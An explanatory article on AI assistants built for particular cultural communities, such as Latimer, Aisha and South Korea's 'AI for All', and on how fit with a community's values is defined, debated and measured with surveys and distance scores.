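# Language assistants built for particular cultural communities: how well they fit those communities' values and tasks

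## What is a culturally specialised assistant?

A culturally specialised assistant is an AI assistant adapted, by any technical means, to serve one cultural community. A community here means people who share a language variety, norms or a history but still differ among themselves. The usual alternative is a general-purpose model, a language model that a company sells or releases for everyone, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Specialised assistants include chatbots that small companies and nonprofits run for Black Americans, national services with government funding, and translation apps for small language communities. Most of their users could use a general-purpose assistant instead, so it matters whether the adaptation benefits them.

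### How an assistant is made

Developers start with a neural network whose parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, are random. In pre-training, they feed it enormous amounts of text from websites, books and computer code, and have it predict each fragment from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts, writing styles and the opinions that recur in the text. It learns little about dialects or customs that rarely appear there.

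The network can now continue a passage, but it does not yet answer questions reliably. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They first use sample requests paired with good replies (instruction training), then judgments about which of two replies is better (preference training). Paid raters make these judgments, or another model does so by applying written guidelines. Much of what users experience as an assistant's character comes from this stage, including how blunt it is, which requests it declines and which way it leans on a moral question.

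After that the parameters normally stay fixed, and the system prompt and retrieval shape each reply. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message, and the user usually never sees it. In retrieval, software fetches documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, an arrangement engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A common method turns every passage in a collection into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software does the same to the question and selects the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

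### Where a community can enter

A community can shape the product at any of these stages. Its members can write or record training data. They can also rate replies, so that preference training moves the model toward answers they would give themselves. Someone can write the community's norms into the system prompt, or use cultural prompting, which means instructing the model to answer from or for a named culture. The builder can have the model retrieve from the community's own newspapers and archives instead of the open web. The builder can also adapt the interface by choosing the accent of a synthetic voice, the app that hosts the assistant, and whether older people can reach it by telephone.

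Pre-training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, while writing a system prompt takes an afternoon. *AI Use Cases for GPTs*, a guide for teachers from NYU Steinhardt, describes custom chatbots that a user can personalise with knowledge, content and instructions, without any training. Most small builders therefore work on the upper layers and rent or download the rest. The model underneath, called the base model, is very often a general-purpose one.

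This makes it harder to compare specialised and general assistants. Both may run on the same base model, or on closely related ones, and differ only in some instructions and a database. If the specialised assistant does better, those additions are the reason, but it may do worse simply because its builder has not yet moved to this year's base model.

### Three assistants for Black Americans

Latimer, named after the inventor Lewis Latimer, has changed its base model at least once. When the company announced it in October 2023, CDO Magazine's *New Large Language Model Application, Latimer, Sets Path to Create Equity* (2023) described it as Meta's model with African American historical and cultural data added. The marketing software company HubSpot identified that model as Llama 2 on its blog. In a later interview with AdMonsters, published as *John Pasmore's Inclusive ChatGPT Alternative,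 Latimer, Champions the Fight Against AI Bias*, the founder said that Latimer's database "sits on top of OpenAI's LLM" (large language model) and that the company would try other base models in future.

Latimer's distinctive feature is its database. Pasmore told AdMonsters that it held textbooks, dissertations, public-domain documents and exclusive material from the New York Amsterdam News, a Black-owned newspaper more than a century old. WNYC Studios also reported the newspaper's licensing agreement with Latimer. When a user asks about a person or an event, the system draws its answer from this collection. Pasmore gave much the same account on a Brookings Institution podcast, *How Black tech founders are advancing innovation* (2025), where he dated the launch to January 2024 and said the company was looking to add data on Indigenous and Latin Caribbean cultures. He also called Latimer a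 large language model, as the launch publicity had, but the product he described is better understood as a retrieval system built around someone else's model. He did not say in any of these accounts how much fine-tuning, if any, the product has had, and he did not name its base model in the 2025 podcast.

Less is known about ChatBlackGPT, which Erin Reddick launched on 19 June 2024. According to CRN's *Is ChatBlackGPT The Answer To GenAI Bias?*, it began in beta as a plugin for OpenAI's own product, so it depended on an OpenAI model then. It is unclear which model it has used since. *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (Egede, Al Haque and colleagues, 2025) compared its answers with ChatGPT's and described it as a tool made "with, by, and for Black people", but did not name its base model. The comparison may have been between two closely related OpenAI models.

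Aisha is the newest of the three, and its builders have disclosed more about how it works. Onyx Impact, a nonprofit that researches media, released it on 25 June 2026 with a partner company, Chromatics AI. At a 16 June demonstration covered by The Washington Informer, Chromatics' chief technical officer, Mohamed Mann, said Aisha is trained on simulated conversations from Onyx Impact, not on users' chats. He said its web searches prioritise Black media outlets and that it sends more complicated questions to Anthropic's Claude, which he called a "second brain". The app also has a voice meant to sound like a Black woman's, a daily Black history fact and a feed of articles from Black publishers. In the demonstration, it assumed the user was Black. Kia Sims, a manager at Onyx Impact, described the app's perspective to AFRO as "Black forward, but not exclusive".

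Aisha's builders have worked on training data, sources, voice and interface. They have not named the model that handles everyday questions, explained who or what wrote the simulated conversations, or described how the system decides that a question is complicated. This last gap matters for testing, because a test of Aisha against Claude on difficult questions may be comparing Claude with the same model plus whatever instructions and search results Aisha's builders attach.

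### A national chatbot in South Korea

A regional model is one developed or adapted for a particular country or language area. Its backers call it sovereign when they present it as a national alternative to foreign models. South Korea's government, for example, wants to offer a free domestic service called "AI for All". Roughly half of the country's 51 million people used generative AI apps in February 2026, and nearly 23 million used ChatGPT, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026). Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, have built competing versions of the service. All three are due to launch on 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

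Here the specialisation extends to the base model. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) lists the models each group plans to use, all of them Korean. SK Telecom relies mainly on its own A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters, KT on its Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, and Kakao on its Kanana alongside models from LG AI Research. The government also set quotas, according to *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)* (서, 2026). At least 50% of each service's models must be domestic models that meet the standard of a separate state foundation-model project, at least 30% must be domestic models from other companies, and no more than 20% may be foreign. It is unclear whether these percentages count models, questions answered or computing time.

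The companies are building their assistants' interfaces on habits that Koreans already have. 김 (2026), in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*, describes an SK Telecom assistant that people can reach by phone call or text message, a Kakao one inside the KakaoTalk messenger, and a KT one that will also run on televisions. 안 and 정 (2026) report in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수* that SK Telecom plans to let users obtain 83 kinds of official certificate, and that it chose phone and text access partly with older people in mind.

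The announcements cover models, chips and features in detail but do not describe the make-up of the training data or say whose preferences shaped the models' replies. The state has visibly policed the models' provenance. Naver, the country's largest mobile platform operator, lost its place in the foundation-model project in January, and Nam attributes the decision to doubts about the "data independence" of its model, HyperCLOVA X, rather than about the model's ability. A model could pass such a test without anyone checking whether its judgments resemble those of Koreans.

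### Adi Vaani and the small languages

India's Adi Vaani faces a more basic shortage, of text and recordings in the languages themselves. It is a translation and language platform for tribal communities and only loosely an assistant. The Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched it on 1 September 2025, and a consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi built it with other technical institutes and state Tribal Research Institutes. It began with Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. By November 2026 it translated text in nine languages, according to a government factsheet summarised in Prokerala's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026). It also offered speech translation, video subtitling and more than 300 beginners' language primers.

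The community contributes to the bottom layer. Native speakers provide words, sentences and voice recordings, language experts check them, and the developers retrain the models as more data arrives. The target for each language is about 100,000 sentence pairs (a sentence and its translation) and 100 hours of speech. By mid-October 2026 the state institutes had supplied about 1.39 million sentences across ten languages, enough on average to meet the text target if all of them are paired. They had also supplied around 300 hours of speech, less than a third of what ten languages would need.

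The factsheet, as Prokerala reports it, does not include the base model's name or a score for translation quality. It lists about 6,500 users a month, in a country whose 2011 census counted roughly 104 million members of Scheduled Tribes. That reach is small, even allowing for the many members who speak other languages.

### Values fit and task performance

The builders of the three assistants for Black Americans make similar complaints about general-purpose models. Pasmore told the Brookings podcast that the models' data lack depth on cultures other than those of European descent. ChatBlackGPT's website blames mainstream narratives that overlook or misrepresent Black people's experiences and histories, as quoted in The Student Life's *Erin Reddick, ChatBlackGPT founder, pioneers culturally aware AI*. Sims told AFRO that other platforms treat the white perspective as the default.

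South Korea's official reasons are different. Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, cites the digital divide and dependence on foreign firms, which can raise prices or withdraw a service. President Lee Jae-myung added national security and control over national data, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). None of these aims requires a chatbot to answer differently from ChatGPT.

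Claims about how well an assistant serves a community need two separate measures, values fit and task performance. Values fit is how closely the assistant's judgments match the spread of judgments within the community. Members of a community disagree, so if six in ten hold one view and four hold another, an assistant that always gives the majority view fits less well than it seems to. Task performance is how well the assistant does what users ask, judged by accuracy, usefulness or outcome.

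Pasmore has given an example in which two assistants may perform a task equally well but differ in how well they fit a community's values. In a TechCrunch article that gsmcompare reproduces, he recalled people asking ChatGPT about the Underground Railroad, the network through which enslaved Americans escaped to the North. ChatGPT referred to runaway slaves, while Latimer used "enslaved" or "freedom-seeking people". A pupil could learn what the Underground Railroad was equally well from either answer, but the wording implies a judgment about the people who fled, and Latimer's is probably closer to what many Black Americans would prefer. The evidence is limited to a founder's recollection about his own product, with no survey to support it. Pasmore attributed the difference to training data, but if Latimer was by then a database on top of OpenAI's model, the wording could just as well have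 come from a retrieved passage or the system prompt.

An assistant's fit with a community's values and its performance on that community's tasks can also rise or fall together. When AdMonsters' interviewer asked which inventor improved the filament in light bulbs, ChatGPT acknowledged Lewis Latimer's contribution only after the interviewer asked about him by name. The omission left the answer incomplete and slighted the people whose history it is. A gain on one measure can also come with a loss on the other. Egede and colleagues found that ChatBlackGPT gave more historical context than ChatGPT and acknowledged users' identity more readily, but its prose was harder to read.

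Adi Vaani's usefulness depends almost entirely on task performance, because a translation must first of all convey the meaning. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has also made promises about the quality of his country's new chatbot. AsiaOne reports that he put it at almost 90% of the standard of some paid foreign services, and The Korea Herald reports that he called it on a par with global companies' services. Neither outlet reports a test behind the claim. Such a figure might be useful to someone who needs a residence certificate, but that person could learn very little from it about how the chatbot will answer a question about moving an ageing parent into a care home, on which Korean families do not all agree.

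## Whose values should the assistant be aligned with?

Suppose a builder wants an assistant to answer the question about the ageing parent and the care home in line with Korean values. The builder has to decide which Koreans to ask, and whether to ask about family duty in general or about this parent and this home. Respondents may also hold one view themselves and believe that most Koreans hold another, so the builder has to decide which of the two to use. Any of these choices can change the result, so "the community's values" is still too vague a target for training or testing an assistant.

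*Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of more than 90 papers, none of which explicitly defined "culture". The researchers measured stand-ins for it instead, such as values or demographic groups. Plum and colleagues treat culture as a process in which people create and dispute shared meanings, with power relations shaping the outcome. If they are right, any record of a community's values will go out of date, and some members will object to it from the start.

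### Matching a spread of judgments

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, give a more exact version of values fit, which they call cultural value alignment. They define it as a language model's ability to respond, across a wide range of culturally sensitive situations, in ways that match the distribution of value-grounded judgments within a community. A value-grounded judgment is a verdict together with the values behind it, such as "she should move to the home, because her safety comes first". The distribution is how common each such judgment is among the members. In symbols, the aim is

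$$p_\theta(s \mid x, c) \approx p_c(s \mid x)$$

Here *x* is a question, *c* is the community, and *s* is a list of scores for how strongly an answer expresses each value. The left side is how often the model produces each pattern of values when it answers for that community, and the right side is how often the community's members do. The two should agree on each question, so a close match on questions about weddings does not make up for a poor match on questions about care homes.

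The right side is a weighted average over individual members, and someone has to choose the weights. With equal weights, each member counts once. A builder who recruits people through an app that students use gives students extra weight, perhaps without noticing.

Matching a distribution is also an odd goal for a product that gives one reply to one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists three ways for a model to accommodate disagreement. It can present the range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), take on a particular perspective when asked (steerable pluralism), or answer in proportion to the population's views (distributional pluralism). *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) explains that under distributional pluralism, a model's sampled answers should be divided where the population is divided. If Koreans split six to four on care homes, each person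 who asked would have a 60% chance of getting one recommendation and a 40% chance of getting the other. That makes sense for a model standing in for survey respondents, but it is a poor way to advise anyone. An adviser would do better to set out both positions and say roughly how common each is. Testers can still use the distribution to check whether the assistant has left out a large part of the community.

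### Why not one standard, or one per user?

The obvious alternatives to aligning an assistant with a community's values are a single standard for everyone and a separate one for each user. General-purpose models have mostly used a single standard, because preference training usually pools the raters' judgments. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that developers often present this averaging as democratic, although it smooths away legitimate differences between groups.

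Personalisation avoids the averaging. Plum and colleagues lean toward it when they define cultural reasoning partly as adjusting output to individual users' expectations. Yao and colleagues object that personalisation takes a lot of data about each person and offers nothing to a new user. They also argue that a person's own preferences cannot settle what is appropriate among other people. In one of their sample requests, a user wants a message declining a blind date that her elders have arranged, without hurting their feelings. Her preference is clear, but she wants help finding words the elders will not find rude, and for that the assistant has to know what people like them expect.

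Yao and colleagues treat knowledge of the community as a starting guess that a user's own values should override once she has expressed them. This seems right to me only if the assistant can distinguish evidence about the community from evidence about the user. The approach also makes mistakes about the community less harmful, since the user can correct them.

### Asking the members

Yao and colleagues built Re³Culture, an October 2026 dataset of judgments from people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The abstract gives the number of participants as more than 700, but the counts by country add up to 924: 210 in China, 186 each in Japan and South Korea, and 342 in Singapore.

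Prolific, a common recruitment platform for academic studies, had only dozens of annotators in China and Singapore and hundreds in Japan and South Korea, so the team hired local annotation companies. This cost $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea, and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including fees. At three hours per person, a panel the size of Japan's would cost about $16,000, which a small nonprofit might be able to afford.

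The companies screened people on nationality, ethnicity, residence, main language, family background and the culture they identified with, looking for people whose answers were consistent with one another. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models. The team then sought a mix of ages and genders, and also of regions in China, big-city and other residents in Japan and South Korea, and ethnic groups in Singapore. It does not claim that the samples represent national populations.

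Participants chose their situations from a pool of questions that the team had collected from real chat logs and existing datasets. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and other models to remove questions that facts alone could settle, that seemed contrived, or that got much the same answer from models responding as members of different cultures. Each participant picked a topic and a question, then rated the question from 1 to 5 for cultural importance, distinctiveness and plausibility. The team kept only questions that scored at least 4 on all three. The dataset therefore leans toward matters on which people expect their culture to differ from others, and the pool depended partly on how language models represent cultural differences.

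For each question, participants selected relevant values from a short list, added any that were missing, and ranked them. They then wrote a reply guided by the ranking and listed behaviour to avoid. Participants did this twice, first reporting what their community broadly expects today and then their own views. They also filled in two standard values questionnaires and wrote ranked principles for each topic, such as caring for one's parents' well-being.

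The resulting data has 6,402 answered situations covering 4,219 different questions, or about 1.5 people per question. That is too few to show how Koreans divide over any single question, which the definition requires. The data can show the spread of answers only across a whole topic or questionnaire.

### Personal values and perceived ones

One participant in Singapore considered whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. Answering for the community, the participant ranked modesty first, then rewarding competence, then social harmony. The participant's personal ranking left out modesty and social harmony and put rewarding competence first, followed by personal growth and being genuine.

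Across the dataset, the personal and perceived profiles are similar but not identical. Yao and colleagues suggest that people's picture of their community favours its most visible norms, can repeat stereotypes, and may lag behind changes in what members actually think. Their quality checks probably widened the gap in the written answers, because reviewers sent work back when more than 80% of a participant's paired answers were highly similar. Someone who really agreed with the community almost every time would have had to revise. However, the questionnaires, which were not subject to that rule, also show a gap.

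Whether a builder needs perceived norms or members' personal views depends on the request. Perceived norms are the better guide for the woman declining the blind date, who needs to know what her elders expect. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home may be better served by personal views, since an assistant based only on perceived norms could say that everyone expects a sacrifice that few members would ask for. Builders who generate their data with a language model should be especially careful, because the simulated members in this study were mostly closer to the perceived views.

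### Differences inside a community

A questionnaire measured ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction, on a six-point scale. The average gap per value was 0.306 points between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 points between whole cultures. A builder therefore learns only slightly more about someone's values from whether they are Japanese or Korean than from their age group or region within Japan.

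Two features of the study probably make the figures look closer than they would elsewhere. Small groups produce noisier averages, which inflates the differences between them. All four cultures are also Asian, and three share a Confucian history, so a comparison that included Sweden or Nigeria might well find larger gaps between cultures. Even so, samples restricted to one demographic group matched the full community less well than random samples did, so noise does not explain all the variation inside communities.

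A company that asks its own young, urban staff to rate replies may end up with an assistant that fits young, urban people. The assistants for Black Americans could have a similar problem. Onyx Impact's manager described Aisha's perspective as "Black forward", but that perspective could belong mainly to the people who wrote the simulated conversations, and users of another generation or region might not recognise it as theirs.

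### General values and particular cases

Survey results about a community's values, which many builders would like to put in the system prompt, may be a poor guide to what people prioritize in a concrete situation. Yao and colleagues compared participants' questionnaire answers with the same participants' rankings of values for specific questions. When a participant ranked two values unequally for a question, the questionnaire put them in the same order about 53% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

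The test is rough because GPT-5.4 had to translate the participants' chosen values into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any errors in that step would pull the result toward chance. But participants' priorities also changed with the topic, which no fixed ranking could capture. On law, rights and social justice, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153, as shares of the total). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction more weight (0.361 against 0.115). An assistant instructed that "Koreans value harmony" would have to guess which value to put first on a given topic.

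Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, found a similar weakness in models imitating 207 Reddit communities' reactions to news about Covid-19. Telling the models which community they were imitating helped them reproduce its overall attitudes, but helped much less with predicting its reactions to a particular article. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on that task rose only from 59% to 63%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 63% to 62%.

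Builders need answers to concrete questions, and community members should help choose those questions. Singaporeans in Re³Culture picked religion and politics about two percentage points more often than the four-country average. These differences are small, but the communities also favoured different specific situations within broad topics. A test written for Seoul may therefore miss what matters in Singapore, even if it is translated well.

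### What a preferred reply reveals

A model trained on community members' preference judgments may not learn their values. Yao and colleagues investigated this using PRISM, an existing dataset in which a varied group of people compared language models' replies and commented on their choices. They looked at conversations about values or controversial subjects, where value agreement should matter most.

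Only 11.4% of the comments, from 775 conversations, gave agreement with the user's values as a reason. Helpfulness came up in 55.7%, factual content in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%, and a comment could give several reasons. The share citing values was 5.7% for the pairs of replies with the most similar values, rose to 15.5% and 13.9% in the middle groups, and fell to 10.4% for the pairs with the most different values.

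People do not always know or state why they prefer something, and a reply may seem helpful because it shares the reader's assumptions. The true influence of values could therefore be well above 11.4%, but a builder cannot measure it from the choices alone. Using members' ratings will probably make an assistant more useful to them, but the builder should count that gain as task performance unless separate evidence shows that the assistant also fits their values better.

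Bare answers have a similar limitation, since people with different priorities can give the same answer. Participants in Singapore were asked whether, in a heatwave, neighbours should press residents to follow a request to set their air conditioning to 25°C. Two of them, speaking for themselves, said the neighbours should leave it to each resident. One ranked educating people with facts and figures first, followed by using resources wisely. The other ranked people's freedom to choose their own lives first, then keeping participation voluntary, then adapting support to individual needs.

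If the building's manager proposed to post every flat's electricity use in the lift, the first participant might welcome the idea because it supplies facts and could save energy. The second would probably see it as another form of the same pressure. An assistant trained on their shared answer could not predict this disagreement, but one trained on their reasons might.

Asking people to rank their values seems to capture something about their actual priorities. A language model acting as judge found 95.3% of the written replies consistent with the participant's ranking, and 84.5% consistent when the researchers swapped the top two values. But most replies fitted either order, so a builder with little money should probably find out which values people consider relevant before paying for careful rankings.

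### When a majority norm harms some members

An assistant that matches a community's judgments will match the harmful ones too. Suppose a young woman in a country where most adults reject homosexuality asks whether being attracted to women means something is wrong with her. If most of her neighbours would say yes, an assistant that matched their judgments would usually say yes too.

Pluralists, who want AI to accommodate many value systems, argue that a single standard can do harm. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that a global system built on one doctrine reproduces cultural hegemony at scale. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* describes how aligning AI to a single target lets dominant groups' preferences suppress minority perspectives. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that fundamental human values are plural and sometimes cannot be reconciled.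 If Berlin was right, there is no single correct set of values for developers to find and apply to everyone.

This is a good argument for letting Black Americans or Santali speakers have assistants that do not treat the surrounding majority as the norm, but a weaker one for deferring to the majority inside such a community. The young woman is in the minority among her neighbours, as they may be among the world's AI users, so a pluralist who protects them from a dominant group has the same reason to protect her. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a compatible position, that preferences are evidence about what alignment requires but cannot be its final standard.

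Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that assistants should meet the same minimum standards in every culture. They want developers to train assistants for competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. By lawfulness they mean predictable rules that bind everyone, so an assistant should not help with a bribe even where bribery is normal. Within these limits, an assistant's language and manners should suit the user, and so should its advice on matters where neither side is simply right, such as individualism against collectivism. They call advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age incompetent, so on their account the assistant should adapt to Korean families on the care-home question.

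Their case rests on how common harmful norms are. They cite UNICEF figures showing that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. They also cite surveys that found majorities opposed to homosexuality across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. They point out that proportional matching would make an assistant express misogyny as often as the population does.

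Some of Kazeev and Phan's evidence is weaker than it looks. They count getting jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections, among majority-held values, citing surveys in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common. But the respondents were reporting that the practice is common, and many may resent it. A builder who took their answers as approval could defer to a norm that members do not endorse. The finding that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon called taking a bribe "never justifiable" is better evidence.

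Critics can reply that the floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness is itself a set of Western, post-Enlightenment values. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence comes from within a tradition. They answer that each part of the floor can be checked against something other than popular opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably. They say that gender roles have no such check.

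That answer may admit values that Kazeev and Phan want assistants to reject. Under their test, a value belongs among the legitimate trade-offs if no external benchmark makes one side correct and both sides respect the floor. Some traditional views of gender roles would seem to pass. The floor works well for bribery and for the young woman's question, because calling her attraction an illness is false. It is much less clear whether the floor rules out helping a family exclude marriage candidates of another caste. The assistant could do that accurately, honestly and competently, and the choice of a spouse may break no law. Kazeev and Phan want assistants to reject caste segregation, but for that they need a further principle about people's equal standing.

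*Positive Alignment* suggests anchoring assistants to values that recur across many cultures, including bodily and psychological safety, the ability to form relationships, and the exercise of agency. These values protect individual members more directly than accuracy does, but communities will disagree about what agency includes, such as what a daughter may refuse.

Another question is who writes the floor. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a strand of research that asks for legitimate input from the people an AI system affects. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair procedure can still produce a bad norm, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever raters a company paid. They would publish the floor in numbered versions and let affected communities challenge it. OpenAI has raised a related concern about its own power, saying that if it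 trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions very broadly.

OpenAI nevertheless sets some minimum standards. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public account of how its models should behave, called human safety and human rights paramount. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* adds that the Spec's rules apply everywhere and limit what a local version may change.

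The United Arab Emirates is a hard test of that policy. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI also plans to adapt the global ChatGPT there to Emirati law and to tell users when a restriction applies. Semafor gives an example: in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, someone who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request breaks local law. The specialised version is meant to use the local Arabic dialect. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* cites one source as saying that the UAE wants this version to follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The president's brother, who is also the national security adviser, leads G42.

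Kazeev and Phan would treat these two cases differently. They accept that companies will obey laws requiring an assistant to omit information, but ask that the assistant disclose the omission where it legally can, as the planned notices would. They object to laws that force an assistant to assert falsehoods. A chatbot promoting the monarchy's official position might say nothing false and still mislead people about their own community, because when they hear that position in the local dialect, they can easily mistake it for their neighbours' opinion.

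## How is fit with a community's values measured, and can the measurements be trusted?

Measuring values fit means comparing the spread of a community's judgments with the spread of the assistant's. Survey organisations have already collected the community's judgments for many countries. The World Values Survey, for example, has asked people about family, religion, work and politics since 1981. The standard way to get the assistant's judgments is to give the model the same questionnaire.

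### From questionnaire to score

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked models how important family is in human life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), and told them to reply with only a number. The original question says "your life", but models tend to decline questions about their own lives. Other testers also instruct the model to answer as a person of a particular nationality. They either ask many times and count the answers, or read the probability that the model gives each option, if the developer makes it available.

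The next step is to compute a distance from the human answers. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, use a normalised value alignment score:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\text{model answer} - \text{human mean}|}{\text{scale maximum} - \text{scale minimum}}$$

If a community's answers to a question average 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2.5, the gap is 0.9. The scale is 3 points long, so the score is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.70. The tester then averages the scores over all the questions.

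Libovický's comparison of human populations suggests that an average of 0.70 is poor. With every answer scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the average squared gap between two countries' mean answers was 0.009 for the United States and Britain and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. The square root of 0.069 is about 0.26, so German opinion would score at least 0.74 against Iranian opinion. An assistant built for Iranians that scored 0.70 on the same questions would therefore match Iranian opinion less closely than German opinion does.

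The score also depends on the mean, which can hide disagreement within a community. If half the members answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5, the mean is 3. A model that always answers 3 then gets the maximum score of 1, though no member gave that answer, while a model that always answers 1 gets only 0.5, though it agrees with half the members.

### Comparing whole distributions

Testers can avoid this problem by comparing the full spread of answers. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the share of the community giving each answer and *Q* is the model's share, the tester averages the two into a third distribution, *M*, and measures how far each lies from it:

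$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no answers. The model that always answers 3 therefore gets 1 for the divided community, the worst possible result.

Most cases fall in between. Suppose Koreans split six to four in favour of a care home and the assistant always recommends one. Then *P* is (0.6, 0.4), *Q* is (1, 0) and *M* is (0.8, 0.2). The first sum comes to 0.151 and the second to 0.322, so the divergence is about 0.24. An assistant whose answers also split six to four would have a divergence of 0.

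This measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a community answers 1, a model that always answers 2 scores as badly as one that always answers 5. Zahraei and colleagues also report the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for order by measuring how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the community's.

Neither distance measures how answers to different questions are related. People who want religion to play a larger part in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the spread of answers to both questions while pairing them in ways that few members of the community would. Libovický therefore treated each run of the questionnaire as one respondent, calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, and compared the pattern with the human one. In its best set-up,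 a small model from the French company Mistral was about as close to American averages as Western countries are to one another. But its answers were too consistent with one another, and its pattern of correlations was 1.62 units from the American one, while any two human populations differed by only 0.64 to 0.95. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) likewise argues that a test of representativeness needs both the spread of answers and the correlations between them.

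The same Mistral model's results also depended heavily on the procedure. When the model explained its reasoning before answering, its average squared gap from American answers was 0.022 if Libovický sampled many replies, but 0.188 if Libovický took only the most probable one. The larger figure is nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples per question, whereas earlier studies typically took between one and ten.

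### Khan and colleagues' robustness tests

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind such scores. Stability means that a model's apparent leaning stays the same despite trivial changes in how the tester asks. Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make the model answer like people from a named country. The tests covered five leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

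Researchers tested the stability of models' answers using 180 survey questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". Separately, they asked models to give an option's wording instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that. The comparison doesn't account for how much the same changes would move people's answers, which also depend on how a survey presents its options.

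In a second stability test, Khan and colleagues looked for values that the models did not state. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 100 pairs for each of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six value dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. The researchers varied whether a model saw the letters side by side, the number of points on the scale, the model's role (hiring manager, career coach or applicant), and whether it gave reasons before its rating.

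Of the 24 combinations of a change and a value dimension, 14 showed a statistically significant effect. Asking for reasons had a large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation (effect size 0.770) and almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). Not all of these changes are trivial, though, since an applicant and a hiring manager might reasonably judge a letter differently, and having to give reasons can change people's judgments too.

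To test extrapolability, each model answered Hofstede's 24-question survey as a typical person from each of 13 countries, making 65 model-country pairs in all. The team grouped the countries by similarity on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer dimensions and checked whether the groups matched. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. With most of the dimensions, it rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groups, partly because a larger subset shares more of its data with the full set. Human answers followed much the same pattern, so the problem lies with short questionnaires more than with language models. Whether people or models answer it, a test that covers only family and religion is a poor guide to what a community thinks about work or law.

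The steerability test compared the answers of models imitating people from each of the 15 countries with the answers of people who live there. When the models were simply told to answer as a typical person from the country, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the human populations were from one another. Software that searched for a better prompt, using half the questions and their human answers as training data, reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, a country's answers were on average closer to those of other countries than to those of a model imitating it. Because changing the prompt helped so much, a failure with one prompt does not prove that a model cannot imitate a country.

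### Choosing the evidence

Khan and colleagues then showed how a test's format can create a finding. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving people from different countries, and reported that it valued lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar choices covering 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option every time.

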